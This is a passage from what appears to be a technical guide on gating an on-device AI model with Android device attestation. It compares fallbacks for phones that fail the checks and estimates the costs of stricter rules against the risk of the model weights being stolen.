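Keeping individual records for 90 days would cover the two-month head start that Licel claims for leaked keys. After that, the developer can delete them and keep daily totals. The developer should put account numbers through a keyed hash and store the secret key apart from the log. An ordinary hash of a phone number offers little protection, because anyone with the log can hash every possible number and look for a match.

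### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What the user gets | Main drawback | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Poorer answers, but still offline | The developer has to maintain a second model | Phones that will never pass |
| Inference on a server | The full model's answers | Needs a connection, and requests leave the phone | People who need better answers |
| Delay with retry | The full model, later | Waiting | Outages and temporary errors |
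| Refusal | Nothing | Lost customers and complaints | Clear evidence of abuse |

The smaller model goes to phones that failed the checks, so the developer must be willing to have its weights leak. Server inference protects the weights, but people may fail the checks on purpose to get free use of the server, so each account needs a usage limit. GrapheneOS users may like server inference least, since many of them chose the system for privacy.

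For temporary errors, Google's *Handle Play Integrity API error codes* recommends retrying after 5, 10 and 20 seconds, then treating the phone as if it had failed every check. A model gate can follow this advice, let the user keep the old model, and still try again in the background a few hours later. The app should add a random delay so that millions of phones don't all retry when an outage ends.

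The server shouldn't relax its rules when an app reports that Google is unreachable, because an attacker can cause that error by blocking the phone's connection to Google. Some problems need action from the user, and Google offers prompts that help users update Google Play or reinstall the app from it.

A stricter update rule should come with a warning period. *Changes to Google Play strong integrity for Android 13 or above* (Bennett, 2025) shows companies how to give employees 90 days to update before blocking their phones. A model developer could give the same notice before applying a stricter rule to the next version.

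Owners of phones with a revoked batch key may also be able to regain access through pinning, which GrapheneOS recommends. The server stores a key from a particular phone and later checks that the phone still has it. If the server registered that key before the batch key leaked, the phone can prove its identity without relying on the revoked certificate. A forger could have registered a key too, so the server should trust only registrations from well before the leak, and the date of a leak is often hard to establish.

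### A policy for 5 million phones

Suppose a developer with 5 million users wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 100,000 people. Even if it also refuses 50 thieves, the honest people outnumber them 2,000 to one. The app should therefore explain the problem and the next step without accusing anyone.

The developer can then treat each group differently. All the numbers here are assumptions:

| Reason for refusal | People | First response | Get the full model |
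|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or temporary error | 40,000 | Retry automatically | 40,000 |
| Problem with Google Play or the installation | 25,000 | Show Google's repair prompt | 20,000 |
| Revoked batch key | 15,000 | Accept a key registered before the leak | 5,000 |
| Attestation never works on the phone | 15,000 | Offer a fallback | 0 |
| Alternative operating system | 5,000 | Accept approved boot keys | 2,000 |
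| **Total** | **100,000** | | **67,000** |

This leaves 33,000 people who need a smaller model or a server. In the earlier cost example, running the model on phones saved $4 million a year, or $0.80 per phone. Serving these people from a server would therefore cost about $26,400 a year, much less than losing them as customers would cost.

A stricter rule changes the numbers considerably. The next table starts with one expected theft a year and a loss of $5 million if the model leaks. The second rule's refusal figure includes Google's 14.5% estimate as a rough guide to how many more people would fail. The third rule's refusals and the effect of both stricter rules on theft are guesses.

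| Rule | Honest people refused | Expected thefts per year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked phone with approved software | 100,000 | 1 | 63% | $3.15 million |
| Also updated in the past year | 825,000 | 0.5 | 39% | $1.95 million |
| Also updated in the past three months | 2,000,000 | 0.4 | 33% | $1.65 million |

Moving from the first rule to the second cuts expected losses by $1.2 million but refuses another 725,000 people. Serving them online would cost $580,000, so the stricter rule is worthwhile with that fallback. Without it, the developer may lose more than the rule saves. If one in ten of those people leaves and each would have brought in $20 a year, the loss is $1.45 million.

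The third rule saves only another $300,000, but serving the additional 1,175,000 people would cost $940,000. The developer should stop at the second rule, though this depends on the guess that the second rule halves the number of thefts. If it prevents only one theft in ten, it saves about $200,000, and the first rule is better.
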